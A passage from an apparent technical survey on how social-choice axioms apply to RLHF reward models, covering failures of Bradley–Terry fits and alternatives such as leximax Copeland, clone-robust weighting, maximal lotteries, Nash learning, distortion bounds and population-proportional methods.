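Theorem 3.1 of Ge and colleagues shows that the problem extends beyond Bradley–Terry. Let ℓ(t) be the loss when the less preferred response has a reward t higher than the preferred one. If ℓ is lower somewhere than at a tie, and is either strictly convex or both convex and nondecreasing, then some set of rankings makes the linear fit fail both axioms. This covers the exponential and hinge losses as well as the Bradley–Terry loss. The theorem assumes complete rankings from every annotator, so missing comparisons don't explain the failure.

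The main proof uses the same idea as the example:

1. Place a, b and c as above and let a suitable majority rank them a, b, c, while the rest rank them c, b, a. This determines roughly where the best weights lie.
2. Add an exact copy of each response. Every comparison now appears four times, so the best weights stay the same.
3. Move the copies slightly, and move the copy of c in a direction that every annotator likes but the fitted weights penalize. If the move is small enough, the best weights barely change, and the copy ends up below c.

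Nasipuri and colleagues note that the published proof has one set of weights wrong, and that correcting it establishes the theorem. The proof uses weights of (1, 1) for the majority's ranking, which would put the copy of c below c. A large enough second weight fixes this, as in the example's (1, 3).

They also measured how often a linear Bradley–Terry fit breaks the axioms on real rankings. Their data came from 2,710 elections in which five people ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. They sampled 500 elections at a time and represented each statement by 768 features from a fixed text model. The fit reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences and 22.71% of the other majority preferences. A linear reward fitted by their own method reversed 0.44% and 1.72%, so most of the violations were avoidable without a richer model. These results are for the rankings used for fitting, and a method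 that matches those more closely won't necessarily do better on new responses.

Richer reward models can fail too. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that both axioms can fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, and that Pareto optimality can fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given a suitable limit on parameter size. Two features and three voters are enough in both cases, but larger models need larger counterexamples. The construction for polynomials uses 4 responses for degree 1, 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. A higher degree may therefore remove the failure on a particular dataset, although no fixed degree prevents it on every dataset. How often large reward models fail in this way remains an empirical question.

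Hollender and Kraiczy think Pareto optimality matters most when the voters are a few written principles, as in Constitutional AI, since large groups of people rarely agree on everything. A violation would then mean that a response gets a lower reward than one that is less helpful, less honest and more harmful.

### Majority labels and single annotators

A natural remedy is to fit the reward model to the majority's choice on each pair. When rewards are unrestricted, the fit then follows the Copeland rule instead of the Borda count. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that, given complete rankings, this fit satisfies both axioms and puts a Condorcet winner first if there is one.

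Ge and colleagues show that, with linear rewards, the remedy restores pairwise majority consistency for essentially any nondecreasing loss. But they also prove that every linear rule that uses only the direction of the majority on each pair fails Pareto optimality, whether or not it minimizes a loss (Theorem 3.7).

The proof uses five voters and nine responses with four features each. One response, c*, has the value 1/5 on every feature and beats all the others by majority. Each of the other eight has the value 1 or −1 on one feature and 0 on the rest. Whatever the weights, one of those eight gets a reward equal to the largest absolute weight, while c* gets at most four fifths of that. So the rule has to put something above c*. But for each of the eight, Ge and colleagues found a set of rankings in which all five voters prefer c* to it and the majority preference between every two responses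 stays the same. The rule gives the same result for all these sets, so whichever response it puts above c*, it commits a violation in at least one set. Ge and colleagues' own proposal, a variant of the Copeland rule, therefore also takes account of which preferences are unanimous.

When every annotator has ranked every response, the guarantees are as follows:

| Reward model | Labels used in fitting | Pareto optimality | Pairwise majority consistency |
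|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Every annotator's | Yes | No |
| Unrestricted | The majority's | Yes | Yes |
| Linear | Every annotator's | No | No |
| Linear | The majority's | No | Yes |

Xiao and colleagues also argue that RLHF works well, despite failing so many axioms, because developers usually pay for only one judgment per comparison. If exactly one annotator judges each pair of responses, each label is a win or a loss, and the standard fit ranks responses by their number of wins, as the Copeland rule does. It therefore satisfies pairwise majority consistency and ranks a Condorcet winner first. Pareto optimality can still fail, because the theorem allows one annotator's judgments to form a cycle among three responses, and the fit then gives all three the same reward. Xiao and colleagues call the good behavior largely incidental, a by-product of saving money.

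Assuming one judgment per comparison is plausible for many datasets, though Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects collect several. Assuming that somebody judges every pair is harder to justify, since nine responses make 36 pairs. That assumption holds when one person ranks all the responses to a prompt, as OpenAI's annotators did with four to nine responses at a time. But then there is no disagreement to resolve within that prompt, and the fitted rewards just reproduce that person's ranking.

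The larger difficulty is that the "majority" for each pair in this theorem is a single annotator's label. Suppose 60% of people prefer y to each of three other responses. If a different randomly chosen annotator judges each pair, y wins all three comparisons only 22% of the time. The fit will agree with the recorded labels, but those labels often differ from what most people want.

The theorem also allows each response to have any reward, so it doesn't contradict the results for linear rewards. A real reward model shares its parameters across prompts and is trained on many similar pairs judged by different people. Their labels conflict just as several judgments of one pair would, so a 60–40 split in the population appears as roughly a 60–40 split in the data. The fit then again resembles a Borda count, with any further errors caused by the model's limited flexibility.

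## Rules proposed in place of the standard reward fit

A linear Bradley–Terry fit minimizes a sum of losses, so a slightly better fit on other comparisons can outweigh a unanimous preference and reverse it. Ge and colleagues therefore proposed a rule that treats unanimous preferences as constraints and doesn't sum losses.

### Filling the ranking from the top

Their rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, needs to know two things about each pair of responses: which one the majority prefers, and whether everyone agrees. It then works as follows:

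1. Give each response its Copeland score, the number of others it beats by majority.
2. Try the responses for first place in order of score. For each one, check whether some weights put it first while respecting every unanimous preference. The first response to pass gets the place.
3. Do the same for second place, keeping first place fixed, and so on down the ranking.

Each check is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly. In the four-response example where the standard fit ranked d below c, a beats three others, b beats two, d beats one and c beats none. The weights (1, 102) pass every check and give rewards of 104 for a, 103 for b, 1 for d and 0 for c. The rule therefore returns the ranking a, b, d, c, which matches the majority's preferences. Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, the linear programs do not penalize large weights.

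Weights of (1, 3) produce the same ranking, but with a gap of 0.01 between d and c instead of 1, and the rule gives no basis for choosing between the two sets of weights. Training the language model depends on the size of the gaps as well as the order, so developers would have to set the gaps some other way.

Ge and colleagues prove that the rule satisfies Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. It also ranks a response first if most annotators do, and a winning response still wins if an annotator ranks it higher. But the rule can produce the same ranking for two groups of annotators separately and a different one for their combined data. In one example with seven responses, a comes first in both groups, but in the combined data b beats all six others and a beats only five. A linear version of the Kemeny rule, which picks the available ranking with the fewest disagreements with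 individual annotators, avoids this problem, but it can violate Pareto optimality, and Ge and colleagues' method for computing it takes exponential time.

Leximax Copeland is slow too, though less so. Ranking 2,000 responses could take about two million linear programs. The rule also returns nothing if no weights satisfy all the unanimous preferences. Ge and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that annotators' rankings are linear.

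Ge and colleagues suggest estimating majorities and unanimity from samples of annotators. That seems reasonable for majorities but risky for unanimity. If 80% of people prefer y to z, five randomly chosen annotators will all prefer y about a third of the time, and the rule would then treat the preference as unanimous. They describe their results as theoretical and did not test the rule on a language model.

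### Correcting the rewards or the data

Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption that annotators' rankings are linear. They give each response y its own correction ε_y:

r(y) = θ · x_y + ε_y

If the majority preferences contain cycles, the method drops enof them to break the cycles, but never a unanimous one. A single linear program then finds the smallest total correction to the rewards for which every unanimous preference and every remaining majority preference holds by a fixed margin. The program always has a solution, and the corrected rewards satisfy both axioms and rank a Condorcet winner first. In the earlier example with length as the only feature, a weight of 1 and a correction of 1.001 would rank the medium response first.

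But the corrections exist only for responses in the data, so developers can deploy only the weights, and the guarantees don't cover the weights alone. Keeping the corrections small also doesn't necessarily produce the best weights. Nasipuri and colleagues give an example with a single annotator in which the program's weights reverse four of six preferences, although other weights would reverse only two. Their final version therefore adds a penalty whenever the weights alone fall short of the required margin.

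On the AI-written statements from the Machine Deliberation dataset, this version reversed 1.39% of unanimous and majority preferences combined, compared with 17.51% for a linear Bradley–Terry fit. Nasipuri and colleagues describe this as a 16.12% reduction, but the rate fell by 16.12 percentage points, which is a reduction of more than 90%. Fitting took 12 minutes instead of 50.

The comparison favors the proposed method, which fits the majority's choices and is then scored on them. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to majority labels would have been a closer competitor. With 768 weights and at most 3,000 pairs, the method could also easily fit the pairs in the data without learning much about other pairs.

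Hollender and Kraiczy keep the ordinary loss and change the comparisons. In the linear setting, each comparison has the direction and length of the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the fit satisfies Pareto optimality, even for pairs that nobody compared, if the comparisons cover all directions evenly, all have the same length, and at least two annotators have different weights. The loss must also be convex and meet a few mild conditions, as the Bradley–Terry loss does.

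The proof relies on symmetry. With such even data, each annotator's loss for fitted weights of a given size depends only on the angle between those weights and the annotator's own. Suppose the fitted weights reversed a preference that everyone shares. Turning them toward the direction everyone prefers, without changing their size, would shrink the angle to every annotator's weights and lower everyone's loss, so the original weights can't have been the best fit.

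Making the directions even is not enough, since Hollender and Kraiczy found a case in which uneven lengths still cause a violation. Lengths are easy to equalize by rescaling each difference before computing the loss. In the four-response example, refitting after this rescaling gives weights of about (−0.40, 2.03). The fit now ranks d above c, as everyone wants, but it also ranks b above a, against a two-thirds majority. The directions in that example are still uneven, but Hollender and Kraiczy prove that majority consistency can fail even when the directions are perfectly even.

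They question whether failing majority consistency is a defect. If annotators have only two sets of weights, majority consistency makes the result jump from one to the other as the split passes 50–50, and a developer might prefer a gradual change. Balancing the directions is harder than equalizing the lengths, because developers would have to reweight comparisons or collect new ones, and covering hundreds of dimensions evenly looks unrealistic for responses sampled from a single model.

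### Discounting near-copies

None of these methods solves the problem of clones. Suppose 52 of 100 colleagues want to eat at an Italian restaurant and 48 at a Thai one. If somebody adds a second, almost identical Italian restaurant and each person has one vote, the 52 may split 26–26, and the Thai restaurant wins with 48. Under the Borda count, adding a clone can have the opposite effect and help one of the similar options win.

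The example of five people choosing colors shows how this affects reward models. With red, blue and green on the list, the standard fit ranks red first. Suppose four nearly identical shades of blue replace the original blue, and people choose between any two of these shades by tossing a coin. Most of red's comparisons are now with blues, and red loses each of these by 3 to 2. The fit then ranks the blues first, although nobody has changed their mind about red, blue or green.

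Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, propose a fit that adding a near-copy barely changes. The copy should get nearly the same reward as the original, and the other rewards should stay about where they were. To achieve this, they give each response a weight w(y), the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to y than to any other sampled response. Near-copies have to divide one region between them. The weights then enter the Bradley–Terry loss:

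L = −Σ w(y) · w(z) · P(y, z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (λ/2) · Σ w(y) · r(y)²

P(y, z) is again the share of annotators who prefer y to z, the first sum runs over all ordered pairs of different responses, and λ sets a small penalty on large rewards. If red and green each get a third of the total weight and the four blues split the remaining third, red comes first, as it did with one blue.

The guarantee assumes that people's choices between two responses approach 50/50 as the responses become more alike. That may not hold if one copy has a small but obvious flaw. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 annotators preferred y to z, and everyone ranked a paraphrase just below z. Weights of ½ for y and ¼ each for z and the paraphrase would still leave z on top.

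Halpern and colleagues point out that the method also depends on how developers represent responses and measure the distance between them. A poor measure could count "take both pills together" and "never take both pills together" as near-copies. Procaccia and colleagues tested their method on answers to a single prompt, with language models as annotators. Adding clones changed the standard reward model much more than the weighted one. This result supports the theory, but a single prompt provides little evidence of how well a similarity measure would work across topics.

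### Choosing at random

Another approach doesn't produce a ranking. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average. To compare two distributions, draw a response from each and record the majority margin between them. A maximal lottery p has an expected margin of at least zero against every rival q:

Σ p(y) · q(z) · [P(y, z) − P(z, y)] ≥ 0, summing over all y and z

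A maximal lottery is the best strategy in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where two players each pick a response and the payoff is the majority margin. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability. In a cycle of three, each response gets a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. The 23 voters' margins were 1 for A over B, 3 for B over C and 7 for C over A, which gives A 3/11, B 7/11 and C 1/11. Against A, B loses by 1 with probability 7/11 and C wins by 7 with probability 1/11, so the expected margin is zero, as it is against B and C.

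Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and others introduced in 2023, trains a language model toward this lottery. Developers fit a model of P(y, z), which can represent cycles, instead of a reward model. They then train the language model to produce responses that people prefer to those of its strongest possible opponent. In practice, the opponent is usually a version of the language model itself.

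Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that, without a penalty for drifting from the original model, the solution is the maximal lottery. They compared a method of this kind with standard RLHF on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using 2,048 simulated choices between colors. With the five people's preferences, standard RLHF made the model answer red almost every time, while the lottery method made it answer blue. When the simulated people's preferences formed an even cycle, the lottery method made the model choose each color about a third of the time, while RLHF made it settle on one arbitrarily. This confirms that training can reproduce the lottery when there are three one-word answers, a much simpler task than generating open-ended text.

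Exact duplicates don't affect a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can, however close they are. The lottery's randomness may also be unwelcome. Two people who ask the same medical question should probably not get different advice because the annotators' preferences formed a cycle.

### How much average welfare a rule can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare methods by how satisfied people are on average with the result. Each person gets a utility u between 0 and 1 from each response, and prefers y to z with probability

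σ(η · (u(y) − u(z)))

η measures how strongly people's choices depend on differences in utility. With η = 10, people choose the better of two responses 73% of the time when the utilities differ by 0.1, and nearly always when they differ by 1. A method's distortion is the highest possible average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest, so the best possible distortion is 1.

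Some loss is unavoidable if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose η = 10 and there are a thousand responses, including one called y. For 31.6% of people, y has utility 1 and every other response has utility 0. For the remaining 68.4%, y has utility 0 and every other response has utility 0.1. The smaller group nearly always picks y and the larger group picks it 27% of the time, so y wins half of its comparisons. Comparisons between the other responses are also even, so no method can tell which response is y. Yet y's average utility is 0.316 and that of each other response is 0.068, a ratio of 4.6. As the utility of 0.1 is made smaller, with the group sizes adjusted to keep the comparisons even, the ratio approaches 5, or η/2.

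The bounds of Gölz and colleagues for large η are:

| Method | No limit on drift from the original model | With a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward learning | At least about η, at most on the order of η² | At least exponential in η, or unbounded |
| Nash learning | About η/2 | About η/2 |
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least about η/2 | At least about η/2 |

Nash learning has the best possible guarantee on distortion, while the distortion of reward learning is unbounded when developers don't draw the two responses in each comparison independently. These are worst-case results and don't show that Nash learning gives higher average utility on ordinary data. In the Pell Grant example, where 80% of customers would mildly prefer not to read about the grant, Nash learning would leave it out too, because a maximal lottery over only two responses follows the majority.

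Better data could help more than a better rule. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild assumptions about the population, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how preferences are distributed, which would let developers maximize average utility directly. Developers would also have to change the method, because Gölz and colleagues show that the lower bound of about η/2 still applies to the Borda count and maximal lotteries even with the extra comparisons.

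### Giving minorities a share

When there is a Condorcet winner, a maximal lottery gives it all the probability, even if only 51% of people prefer it to each alternative. *Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) aims to make the probability of each response reflect the share of people who like it best. Pairwise comparisons don't reveal that share, but they give an upper bound on it. Anyone whose favorite is y prefers y to every other response, so the share of such people can't exceed the lowest share y receives in any pairwise comparison. The method makes each response's probability proportional to this bound.

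| | Five people choosing colors | The 23 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Actual first choices | Blue 60%, red 40% | A 35%, B 39%, C 26% |
| Population-proportional method | Blue 60%, red 40% | A 28%, B 38%, C 34% |
| Maximal lottery | Blue 100% | A 27%, B 64%, C 9% |
| Standard fit, as β grows | Red, approaching 100% | C, approaching 100% |

Kim and colleagues prove that their method satisfies Pareto optimality and that a group's size limits how much it can gain by misreporting. Developers can adjust a setting to shift probability toward the Condorcet winner. The experiments test the method on recommendation tasks and language models.

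Proportionality makes sense for matters of taste, such as which style of poem to write, but less sense for safety. If 5% of people most liked a response with instructions for making a weapon, the model should not give that response 5% of the time. The method is also sensitive to clones. If the list of colors had four nearly identical blues, each would have a ceiling of 50%, set by its contests with the other blues, and red's ceiling would still be 40%. The model would then answer with some shade of blue 83% of the time, although only 60% of people like blue best.
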